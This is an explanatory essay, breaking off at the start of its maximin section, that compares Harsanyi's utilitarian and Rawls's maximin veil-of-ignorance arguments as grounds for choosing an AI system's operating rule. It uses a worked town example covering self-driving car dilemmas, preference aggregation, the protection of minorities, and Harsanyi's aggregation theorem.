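# Harsanyi's utilitarian and Rawls's maximin arguments for choosing an AI operating rule

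## The choice and its parts

An operating rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a general rule that determines what the system does when the people it affects want different things. "Do what most people here would prefer" is an operating rule, and so is a list of things the system must never do to anyone. Some developers write their rules down. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for drafting such principles with the public, gives as an advantage of the method that people can read, cite and argue with the principles.

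The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked which rules people would choose for their society if nobody knew which member of it they would turn out to be. Harsanyi argued that they would choose the rules with the highest average utility, where utility measures how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences. Rawls argued that they would choose rules that guarantee everyone the same basic liberties and then make the worst-off as well off as possible. Neither man wrote about AI, and it was other people who extended their arguments from a society's institutions to an AI's operating rule. That extension is a substantial one. Arrow's *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) points out that Rawls meant his principles for choosing institutions, not for each separate decision about who gets what.

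### A town and its cars

Suppose a town of 100 people, 90 from one ethnic group and 10 from another, has self-driving cars. Occasionally a car's brakes fail and it cannot avoid hitting one of two people. Somebody has to decide in advance how the car chooses between them.

One proposal is to ask the public. Millions of people have judged dilemmas of this kind on the Moral Machine website, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes how to turn the answers of 1.3 million of them into a decision procedure. Each possible outcome becomes a list of 22 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many are pregnant women, doctors or dogs. A program estimates the weight each respondent gives to each feature. The designers average the weights across respondents, and the car chooses the outcome that scores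 higher.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that if a culture puts less value on members of an ethnic minority, cars that follow its preferences will have the same bias. In the town, the 90 want their own group spared, which conflicts with the 10's interest in not being killed.

One might expect the 10 to get their way in about a tenth of the disputes. They get less. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled each group's weights as an arrow and looked only at disputed cases, the ones that the two groups would decide differently. The angle φ between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree: at 90 degrees they rank half of all pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. The averaged arrow lies between the two, close to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the averaged arrow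 turns away from the majority's by an angle δ, where

$$\tan\delta = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi},$$

and the minority wins a fraction δ/φ of the disputes. For a minority of 10 per cent that comes to 9.7 per cent of disputes when the arrows stand 30 degrees apart, 7.0 per cent at 90 degrees, and 2.3 per cent at 150 degrees. The deeper the disagreement, the less the minority gets.

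Those figures are based on the assumption that everyone answers honestly. But a majority that expects the minority to exaggerate can exaggerate too. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever this game reaches a pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither group gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. They assume that all members of a group think alike, which is not true of any real town, but they argue that the problem would remain if views within the groups varied.

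### The candidates

The averaging car is a rough version of aggregation, the operating rule of choosing the action that most satisfies everyone's preferences, in total or on average. It is rough because the arrows in Feffer and colleagues' model all have the same length, so the average doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. A finer version would give a resident's fear of death more weight than a neighbour's prejudice, and might well protect the 10. But because it would still be a sum, a large enough majority with a strong enough wish could outweigh any opposing preference.

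In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives further reasons to distrust a sum of preferences. People have preferences about how others should live, and some of those preferences are malicious. People who have had hard lives often learn to expect little, so a system that counts their preferences will understate what they are owed. Maximising the sum also ignores who gets what.

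The main alternative is an operating rule based on fixed principles, which protects a short list of rights and interests whatever the system could gain by overriding them. In the town, such a rule might forbid the car to take ethnicity into account at all, even if every survey favoured doing so. It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. Gabriel considers human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He finds that rights against interference, such as the right not to suffer violence, are widely agreed on but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods and services would give a designer more guidance but have less agreement behind them.

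Aggregation with a floor lies between the two. It guarantees every person a minimum, so the car might follow the averaged weights as long as no resident's yearly risk of being hit rose above a set limit. The effect depends on the height of the floor, which never matters if it is low enough and leaves the averaged weights with little influence if it is high enough. A fourth candidate is to obey whoever deploys the system, but this lets one person settle the dispute, and Gabriel says that anyone giving an AI instructions may be misinformed or may mean harm.

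### Why people choose rules before cases

One reason an AI needs an operating rule is speed. Gabriel notes that a system working much faster than people cannot wait for instructions at each step, so it needs a default that holds in situations nobody foresaw. A car with no brakes is an extreme case. A rule also makes the system more predictable, but Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 constitution for its models that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and that judgment adapts better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) concludes that a constitution which favours judgment should in principle hold up better as circumstances change. A model that relies on judgment still needs a standard to judge by, and it matters to the 10 whether that standard is the total or their rights.

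The most important reason here is that people who would never agree on a verdict may agree on a rule. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument in 1962 in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. Someone who chooses a rule for a long run of future decisions cannot tell which of them will go her way, since she will be in the winning coalition on some and the losing one on others. She therefore has no group interest to press, and self-interest leads her to the rule that would best serve a person whose wishes fall more or less at random on either side. Everyone else is in the same situation. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who settle the rules of a game before they start. No player knows which rule will help her in a particular round, so each wants the rules that make the best game for an average player.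 Any disagreement left is about how a rule would work in practice, and discussion can help with that.

It would be hard for someone to rig the rule in her own favor. She would have to foresee which issues will come up and how each rule would settle them, and expect her gains on some issues to exceed her losses on all the others. She would then have to win over everybody else, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that the choice of the rule itself, unlike later decisions, needs unanimous consent. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that everyone may consent to a rule under which a majority later decides, since getting everyone's consent every time would take too much time and effort.

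The argument works for people who are sometimes on the winning side and sometimes on the losing side. Buchanan and Tullock themselves say it has little relevance to a society sharply divided along racial, religious or ethnic lines, if those divisions make coalitions predictable and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. The town is such a society, because its 10 minority members and the other 90 all know which side they will be on in nearly every disputed crash. The 10 would veto aggregation, and the 90 would have no selfish reason to offer them anything else.

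### Two veils

Buchanan's condition goes by the name of the veil of uncertainty: people know who they are, but not how a lasting rule will affect them over time. Harsanyi and Rawls use a thicker veil. Behind the veil of ignorance, people choose a rule without knowing which person they will be. Each place that a party to the choice may turn out to occupy is a position, and the town has two, member of the majority and member of the minority. (An AI service would add others, such as that of the non-user whom its decisions still affect.)

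In John Locke's version of the social contract, the parties start with equal political rights but know their sex, race and wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought that most people in this situation could rationally give up their political rights for the sake of order. The result, which Locke accepts as legitimate, is a constitution under which only propertied white men vote and hold office. Rawls's thick veil of ignorance hides such facts so that nobody can use them to bargain.

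Hiding them also removes the bargaining. When a group needs every member's consent, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to hold out for better terms. A party who does not know whether she is one of the 90 or one of the 10 has no reason to do this, since any special term for one group may turn out to hurt her. The parties have the same information and the same motives, so an argument that convinces one convinces all, and one person's reasoning can stand in for the whole town's. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that Harsanyi and Rawls each claimed that everyone would agree to his way of combining people's interests. They cannot both be right, and they disagree about how that single person would reason.

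The two arguments also differ in what the chooser knows. Harsanyi's chooser knows how everyone fares and what everyone likes, and the only thing she doesn't know is which of these people she is. She has to imagine each life with that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. Rawls's parties know much less. They know general facts about psychology, economics and politics, and that they have certain fundamental interests, but not their own aims in life or their society's history. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, adds a difference of purpose that textbooks tend to blur. Harsanyi was describing the moral judgment of one sympathetic and impartial observer, while Rawls's theory also belongs to the social contract tradition, in which people make an agreement and have to live with it.

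Both versions need a list of who one might turn out to be, and people can disagree about who belongs on it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says that people who imagine themselves behind the veil rarely consider that they might be a cow.

### Expected utility and maximin

A chooser behind the veil faces a gamble on who she is, so she needs a decision rule, which is a way to rank gambles. She uses it once, to choose the operating rule, which the AI then follows every day.

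The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Maximin is the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and it uses no probabilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* illustrates choice under uncertainty with somebody who must decide whether to take an umbrella to work when sun and rain are equally likely. With some made-up utilities the two lines of the problem are these:

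- Leave it at home: 100 in sun, 20 in rain. Expected utility ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60; worst outcome 20.
- Take it: 50 in either weather. Expected utility 50; worst outcome 50.

Someone who maximises expected utility leaves the umbrella at home, while someone who follows maximin takes it and would do so even if the chance of rain were one in a thousand.

Arrow writes out both calculations for the veil of ignorance. Suppose that a society has *n* members and that a given arrangement gives member *i* the utility *u<sub>i</sub>*. Harsanyi assumes that a party is equally likely to be each person affected (the equal-chance assumption), so the probability of being any one of them is 1/*n*, and the arrangement is worth

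$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

to everybody behind the veil. That is average utility, and for a population of fixed size the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total. Rawls starts from nearly the same situation and has the parties look for the arrangement with the highest min *u<sub>i</sub>*, the utility of whoever has least. He holds that the parties have no sound basis for any probabilities, equal ones included.

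### From 1945 to AI

The economist William Vickrey had the idea first. In a 1945 paper on measuring utility from people's reactions to risk, he asked which economy a person would choose to join, given "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". The idea took up one paragraph and attracted little notice. Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, admitted that he had read the paper and missed the point.

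Harsanyi reached the same idea independently in 1953, in two pages without symbols. In a second paper, in 1955, he added the requirement that the observer take on other people's tastes. That paper also contains a separate theorem that leads to a weighted sum of utilities without a veil. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit the two papers with opening up the study of social welfare under uncertainty. They find that both papers build a measure of social welfare from the theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had just developed. Rawls published a first sketch of his theory, "Justice as Fairness", in 1957 and the full version, *A Theory of Justice*, in 1971. Arrow compared the two conclusions in his review two years later.

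A few people working on algorithms took up the argument early. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a goal for an AI system that averages the utilities of individual humans, then a Rawlsian variant that uses the lowest utility instead of the average. It adds that a system that helped only the least contented might not be politically realistic. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) uses the veil to justify a measure of total welfare for automated decisions about jobs, loans and policing. It criticizes measures that consider only equality, because an outcome can score better on them even when almost everyone is much worse off.

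In 2020 Gabriel asked what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed. He expects the answer to vary with the kind of system, since a personal assistant and an AI that runs part of a welfare state need different principles. Whatever the system, he thinks people would probably want safety and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control, and perhaps a principle that AI must do most for the people who are worst off. This last principle is Rawlsian. Researchers who want AI to add up preferences have drawn on Harsanyi instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which is critical of them, reports that their case usually rests on his 1955 theorem.

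*Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) argues more generally that the assumptions on which Harsanyi and Rawls disagree, about equal probabilities and appetite for risk, also bear on how people design algorithms. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi 2026) applies Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between choosing rules and choosing within rules to a building in which AI agents act for the owner, the tenants and the grid. The owner and the tenants cannot know what energy prices or the climate will be in 25 years, but they can still agree on a few higher rules that bind every agent and are harder to change than the ordinary ones.

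### The running example

The town's problem now extends from cars to an AI system that helps run its traffic, policing and lending. Each resident's life under the system is scored from 0 to 100 on an index of secure access to liberty, safety and income. The index and all the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Operating rule | Each of the 90 majority members | Each of the 10 minority members | Average | Minimum |
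|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 80 | 10 | 73 | 10 |
| Aggregation with a floor | 74 | 40 | 70.6 | 40 |
| Fixed principles | 65 | 55 | 64 | 55 |

A party behind the veil of ignorance who makes the equal-chance assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being in the majority. For her, aggregation has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 points, the highest of the three, so she chooses it. A party who follows maximin looks only at the last column and chooses fixed principles.

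Neither argument leads to the middle row, aggregation with a floor, though that rule has a good deal to recommend it. Moving to it from aggregation lowers the majority's scores by 6 points each, 540 in all, and raises the minority's by 30 points each, 300 in all, so the majority loses 1.8 points for every point the minority gains. Moving on to fixed principles takes another 810 points from the majority and gives the minority 150, a loss of 5.4 points for every point gained. A party who cared somewhat more about low scores than about high ones could accept the first trade and refuse the second.

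Which rule has the highest expected value also depends on the size of the minority. If the scores stayed the same and only the head count changed, aggregation would have the highest average for a minority of less than a sixth of the town, aggregation with a floor for one between a sixth and three eighths, and fixed principles for anything larger. The maximin party would choose fixed principles at any size, even for a minority of one in a million. The choice of rule therefore depends heavily on whether the parties know the head count and whether they may turn it into a probability.

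The index measures access to certain goods, not utility. A fall from 55 to 10 may harm a person far more than a rise from 65 to 80 would benefit them. Arrow points out that the utilities in Vickrey's and Harsanyi's arguments already reflect people's aversion to risk. Averaging raw index points therefore matches Harsanyi's calculation only if every point is worth the same to the party who chooses.

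The scores are predictions about how each rule would work once in force, and a party could dispute them while accepting everything else in the example. The 80 and 10 in the first row are based on the assumptions that the system reads people's preferences correctly and that nobody games the survey. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the majority has a strong incentive to game it. If the minority then lost every dispute, it might score below 10.

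## How equal chances lead to preference aggregation

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) distinguishes personal preferences between social systems from moral judgments about them. He imagines a wealthy capitalist who opposes socialism because it would make him a minor official at best. This is a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the systems without knowing his place in either, or at least made a serious effort to choose as if he didn't know.

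### The impartial observer

Harsanyi turned this idea into the calculation that Arrow later wrote out. The person who makes the moral judgment is the impartial observer. She has a chance of 1/*n* of being each of the *n* people in a society, and she ranks arrangements by their expected utility, which is the average

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the utility of living person *i*'s life with that person's tastes. Harsanyi gives the example of a dormitory menu with a lot of fish. Someone deciding whether the menu is fair to the students has to base her judgment on whether they like fish, not on whether she does.

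The equal chances give everyone the same weight. Because the observer takes on other people's tastes, their preferences count rather than the observer's own. Utilities are added because the observer maximizes expected utility. Harsanyi meant *W* for social systems, institutions and practices. Using it to choose an AI's operating rule treats the rule as a practice, with *u<sub>i</sub>* standing for how person *i* fares once the system follows it.

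### The minority's share

Let the index points in the running example be utilities, and let *m* be the minority's share of the town. The observer's three averages are

- aggregation: 80(1 − *m*) + 10*m* = 80 − 70*m*
- aggregation with a floor: 74(1 − *m*) + 40*m* = 74 − 34*m*
- fixed principles: 65(1 − *m*) + 55*m* = 65 − 10*m*

As before, aggregation beats aggregation with a floor when *m* is below one sixth. It beats fixed principles when 80 − 70*m* is greater than 65 − 10*m*, which means *m* is below one quarter. So if *m* is between one sixth and one quarter, a town that could choose only between aggregation and fixed principles would choose aggregation, even though aggregation with a floor would do better than either.

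| Minority's share | Aggregation | Aggregation with a floor | Fixed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 70.6 | 64 |
| 20% | 66 | 67.2 | 63 |
| 30% | 59 | 63.8 | 62 |
| 40% | 52 | 60.4 | 61 |

If a more protective rule takes *a* points from each majority member and gives *b* points to each minority member, the observer accepts it once the minority's share exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 6/(6 + 30) for the floor and 15/(15 + 45) for fixed principles.

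The observer protects a minority if it is large enough or has enough at stake, but a very small group can fail to meet either condition. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most a rule can do for one person in a town of a million is raise her from 0 to 100. The observer rejects even that rule if it lowers each of the others by more than about a ten-thousandth of a point.

### A sum without a veil

Someone who distrusts thought experiments about being other people can reach a similar formula without one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also proved what is now known as the aggregation theorem. It relies on the expected-utility axioms, which are conditions on how someone ranks gambles:

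- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C.
- If she ranks A above B, she still does so when there is some chance that the same third gamble will replace both.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, she prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of C is small enough, and prefers B when the chance of A is small enough.

A person who meets these conditions ranks gambles as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Now suppose that every individual meets them, that the ranking made on society's behalf meets them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society's utility for an option *x* must have the form

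$$W(x) = c + \sum_{i} w_i\,u_i(x),$$

a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this using an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, receive fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is the lowest probability of a banana (with a coconut otherwise) that she would accept in exchange for it. Suppose this is 0.6, and Bob's utility for a strawberry, measured the same way, is 0.8. On society's scale, coconuts for both score 0 and bananas for both score 1. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob scores *w<sub>A</sub>*, and the reverse scores *w<sub>B</sub>*.

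If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, the score must be 0.6*w<sub>A</sub>*, because Ann would as soon have a 0.6 chance of a banana and Bob has a coconut either way. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores 0.8*w<sub>B</sub>*. What remains is to find the score *x* of giving Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry together, and for this Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two ways of using a fair coin. In a shared toss, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives both of them coconuts. In a split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them minds which toss it is, so society may not mind either. The shared toss is worth half of *x* and the split toss half of 0.6*w<sub>A</sub>* + 0.8*w<sub>B</sub>*,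 so

$$x = 0.6\,w_A + 0.8\,w_B.$$

If the two weights are equal they are ½ each, and *x* is 0.7.

The comparison of the tosses is the step that people can most reasonably resist. In the shared toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together. In the split toss, one of them always ends up with a coconut while the other does well. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the shared toss, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that this would be a principled ground for rejecting the link between society's ranking and everyone's own. Harsanyi defends the link by arguing that morality should answer to individuals, not to the separate interests of a state or a culture. But a person who objects to the split toss is objecting to how Ann and Bob stand relative to each other, not speaking for a state.

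Others doubt whether society's ranking, which is meant to be impartial, should obey the expected-utility axioms at all. Under those axioms, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them. So if a car must hit one of two people, with equally bad results, tossing a coin is no better than always sparing the same person. Greaves names the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt that the axioms suit such a ranking.

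The theorem also leaves the weights open. If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, a weight can even be negative. All the weights are positive if society must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Without this principle, the theorem is compatible with every row of the town's table. If each of the 10 minority members has *k* times the weight of a majority member, the weighted sum favours aggregation when *k* is below 1.8, aggregation with a floor when *k* is between 1.8 and 5.4, and fixed principles when *k* is higher. The theorem therefore supports a weighted sum, but equal weights need a separate argument, such as the observer's equal chances.

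### From the theorem to an AI system

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes, and later disputes, a standard assumption in the field that an AI serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. The computer scientist Silviu Pitis derives this assumption from axioms in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). The paper considers an AI agent that serves several people, such as a household robot belonging to a married couple. It requires the agent to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent must then maximise a weighted sum of those people's utilities.

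This limits what a designer can do. Pitis points out that the same weights must apply in every situation, so the robot may not favour one spouse in the kitchen and the other in the garden. It also may not apply a curve to the utilities before adding them, for instance one that makes gains to the badly-off count extra. The fourth axiom rules out absolute priorities, too. If the town's system treated a right as more important than any gain, even a one-in-a-billion risk of violating it would outweigh every benefit to everybody else.

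That last point holds whether the sum ranks actions or operating rules, and the theorem doesn't settle which it should rank. An AI that ranks its own actions by the sum follows aggregation. If the town instead ranks operating rules by the sum, it may choose one that contains a floor or a right, and an AI following that rule will not add up preferences from day to day. The distinction mattered to Harsanyi, who was a rule utilitarian.

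Even where the theorem applies, following it can lead a system that acts over time to choose badly. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 today and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding up the discounted values of work and play, the agent values endless play at 1.00, endless work at 3.00, and one day of play followed by endless work at 3.20. So it plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day the values are the same, so it plays again. It never starts working and gets only 1.00. Pitis proves more generally that if the people or goals an agent serves discount the future at different rates, no ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and also keep today's plans in line with tomorrow's preferences, unless the agent remembers something about what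 it has already done for each of them. Pitis's remedy is to have the agent remember one quantity for each goal.

Many people also don't know what they want. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions, and say that she ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if all her functions rank it so. They require that if nobody thinks option B is at least as good as option A, society should not think so either. They show that for every way of picking one utility function per person, society's own set must include a weighted sum of those functions. An AI designed on this basis would have many such sums, and where they ranked options differently it would have to reserve judgment, perhaps by asking.

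### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi's theorems derive a person's utilities from choices between gambles, as Ann's 0.6 was derived from her willingness to swap an apple for a chance of a banana. Sen and the economist John Weymark have objected that these numbers may not measure how well a person's life is going. Suppose *v* is the correct measure of Ann's well-being, and her utility is the square root of *v*. She will then turn down a fair double-or-nothing bet on her well-being. If two people can either have 5 units of well-being each, or 10 for one and 0 for the other, total well-being is the same, but the utilities add up to 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second. Maximising the sum of utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off, which is not utilitarianism in the ordinary sense. If the town's index takes the role of *v*, aggregation with a floor scores very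 slightly higher than aggregation, though both scores round to 8.37. This is a first sign of how much attitudes to risk can matter.

Rawls had a related complaint, that such utilities only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied with the case of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. We can infer that $1,000 has at least a thousand times as much utility for him as $5, and the natural explanation is that he badly needs a large sum and would hardly miss a small one. On this view, a person's choices about gambles measure how important things are to them.

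Greaves thinks that Harsanyi never grasped Sen's point but was right all the same. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. People could say which of two lives was better, but many numerical scales fit such comparisons, and the word "well-being" did not specify which one to use. Harsanyi proposed a scale and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare the problem to measuring boxes in a warehouse. Everyone can see which box fits through the door, but "twice the size" might mean twice the height, surface or volume until somebody chooses.

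This defence works better against the charge of confusion than against someone who does have a firm view about the size of gains and losses, such as Sen. In a dialogue he wrote to make the point, a character standing in for Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles, and the other character answers that they come from introspection.

The dispute matters for AI systems because the theorem justifies adding up numbers that come from people's rankings of gambles, and a system may use numbers from another source. The feature weights in the voting-based car, for example, came from judgments about pairs of accidents, with no gambles involved. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a common machine-learning model in which people are exponentially more likely to choose an option the higher its utility. A program that uses this model infers the strength of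 a preference from how consistently people choose. But someone may be perfectly consistent about a trivial matter and waver over a grave one. A designer who adds up numbers of this sort needs a further argument that they match the ones in the theorem.

### People with different tastes

The observer has to compare a fish-lover's dinner with a fish-hater's, and Rawls doubted that such comparisons between people make sense. Harsanyi answered that the same psychological laws govern everybody, so if I had your biological inheritance and life history, I would have your tastes. Comparing my satisfaction with yours then means comparing two lives I might have led, which is a comparison within one person. He conceded that we know too little psychology to do this reliably, but he thought we can't avoid it, since we constantly decide which relative or friend more urgently needs our time or money.

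Harsanyi also had a fallback argument for people who think that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that he drew an analogy with probability, arguing that an impartial person acts as if she could compare utilities, just as a rational person acts as if she assigned probabilities to events even when she has little evidence. Similarly, a software designer who gives two users' scores equal weight has compared them, whether or not anyone thought about it.

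The errors can be large, though, and they are unlikely to be random. Arrow doubted that people can agree on principles of justice if their experiences differ so much that they can never have the same information. Suppose an observer from the town's majority imagines a minority member's life under aggregation and scores it 30, when the true figure is 10. By the earlier formula, aggregation then appears best until the minority reaches three eighths of the town, but the true threshold is one sixth. For any minority between those two sizes, the observer gets the wrong answer despite being sincerely impartial.

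### People with different beliefs

Disagreement about facts undermines Harsanyi's theorem more than disagreement about tastes does. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows why, using the example of two nations that might share one very powerful AI instead of racing to build rival ones. The theorem suggests that the AI could maximise a weighted sum of the two nations' utility functions, so that they would bargain only over the weights.

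An invented case shows what goes wrong. Ann and Bob own a robot that can do one job tomorrow, either hers or his, and each cares only about their own. Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain and Bob thinks 30 per cent. Each knows the other's view and neither will change their mind. With fixed, equal weights, neither job scores higher, so the robot might as well toss a coin. But both owners would rather it did Ann's job if it rains and Bob's if it stays dry, because Ann then expects a 90 per cent chance of getting her way and Bob expects a 70 per cent chance of getting his.

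Critch proves that if a policy cannot be improved for one party without loss to the other, it must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. After each observation, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to what the machine observed. After one rainy day, the robot's weights are 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one in Ann's favour. After ten rainy days, if the two made the same forecasts each time, they are 59,049 to one. When the parties share the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the relative weights don't change and the policy follows Harsanyi's formula.

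Both owners agreed to this, and each expected to gain by it. Yet Bob ends up with a robot that practically ignores him because he predicted the weather badly. If the town's AI system worked this way, and most of what it observed concerned the majority's habits, which the majority knows best, it would gradually give more priority to the 90.

Pitis replies that when the machine has better information than its owners, a deal of this kind is worse for the group as a whole, so it would be better to align their probabilities with the machine's. The machine could work out what each person would prefer given its own probabilities, and then add up those preferences. Greaves reports a similar view from the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. This approach allows preferences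 to be added, but Ann and Bob each have to accept a policy that looks worse to them than one they could have had. That may be too much to ask in an actual negotiation between two nations. An observer behind a veil is better placed, because she can take on everyone's tastes while using a single set of beliefs.

### Whether equal chances are a rule of reason

In a footnote, Harsanyi gave two justifications for the figure 1/*n*. One is the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Peres (2021) traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace and sees Harsanyi's whole theory as an application of it. The other justification is the purely moral requirement that we give each member's interests the same initial weight when judging a society.

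Rawls accepted that if the parties use probabilities at all, equal ones are reasonable, but he objected to using any probability that doesn't come from evidence. Harsanyi answered with an example in which you are offered a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if candidate X wins the next election and the other paying $100 if X loses. Turning down both would be foolish. If you take the first, you are acting as if X had at least an even chance of winning, and if you take the second, as if X had at most an even chance. Harsanyi concluded that a rational person can't help acting on probabilities, whether she thinks about them or not.

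This is a good argument that the parties will act on some probabilities, but it doesn't establish which ones. A party who acted as if she had a 50 per cent chance of being among the town's 10 minority members would violate none of the axioms. She would expect 45 points from aggregation, 57 from aggregation with a floor and 60 from fixed principles, so she would maximise expected utility by choosing fixed principles. To rule out her probabilities, Harsanyi needs one of the two justifications in his footnote.

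The moral reading of equal chances escapes Rawls's complaint, since a person who gives everybody equal weight isn't estimating anything. But the theory then starts from an impartial premise, so it no longer proves that rational, self-interested people would choose aggregation. That premise is also weaker than it looks, because maximin is impartial too, in that it ranks options by the worst-off position, whoever holds it. The reason for adding up utilities instead of looking at the minimum comes from expected utility.

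Moehler (2018) similarly argues in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions because they built different moral ideals into their models, so neither has won. Many commentators side with Harsanyi because they see the dispute as a question of who applied decision theory correctly. If Moehler is right, a town that chooses the equal-chance assumption for its AI is making a moral decision and would do better to defend it as one.

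### Who counts as a position

The principle of indifference gives no answer until someone has listed the possibilities, and Harsanyi did not always list the same ones. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, finds that in 1982 Harsanyi gave each party an equal chance of occupying any social position, but in 1992 an equal chance of being any individual, with that individual's utility function. The difference matters a great deal when many people share a position, and hardly at all when no two people are equally well off, since there are then as many positions as people. The town has 100 people but only two positions, so an equal chance of each position gives the 50 per cent chance of the previous example, which leads to fixed principles. Weithman corrects this by multiplying 1/*n* by the number of people who hold each position, which restores the 90 per cent and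 10 per cent chances.

That correction requires the parties to know how many people will hold each position, and the number depends on the rule they choose. A society with low taxes has different classes, of different sizes, from one with high taxes. Weithman argues that nobody could work out the sizes in advance for a whole society that maximises average utility. To predict who would take which job at which wage, the parties would need to know how every person trades work against leisure and how much each minds what others have. Lara Buchak, the philosopher whose theory he is criticising, had already replied to this sort of objection. She argued that we can at least imagine laws of human behaviour that predict class sizes, and that there is no reason to hide them behind the veil because knowing them would not tempt anyone to favour herself. Weithman answers that any such laws would depend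 on a society's technology, resources and culture, and that first principles of justice should not vary with these.

His argument is about principles for a society's basic institutions, and he allows that Buchak's approach may suit other questions of distribution. Many AI systems seem to raise those other questions. A bank can run a lending model for a year and count the people it turns down. A system that ran a town's policing, traffic and credit together would be harder to assess this way, because over time it would change who lived there and what they did.

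An AI system also affects people who never use it, and a formula that adds up everyone's utility needs a list of whom to count. In Critch's set-up the list contains the machine's owners, and the best policy for them can harm their neighbours. Pitis's list contains the people or goals that the agent serves, and Harsanyi's contains the members of a society. None of these lists settles whether to include a pedestrian from the next town or people not yet born.

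Who is on the list can change the choice of rule. Suppose that 20 people who live outside the town drive through it every day, and that under each rule they fare as the minority does, because nobody surveyed them. If the list includes only residents, the minority's share is 10 per cent and the observer chooses aggregation. If it also includes the 20 drivers, 30 out of 120 people, or a quarter, are in the worse position. The observer then chooses aggregation with a floor, which scores 65.5 points, while aggregation and fixed principles tie at 62.5.

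## How maximin leads to principles that protect rights

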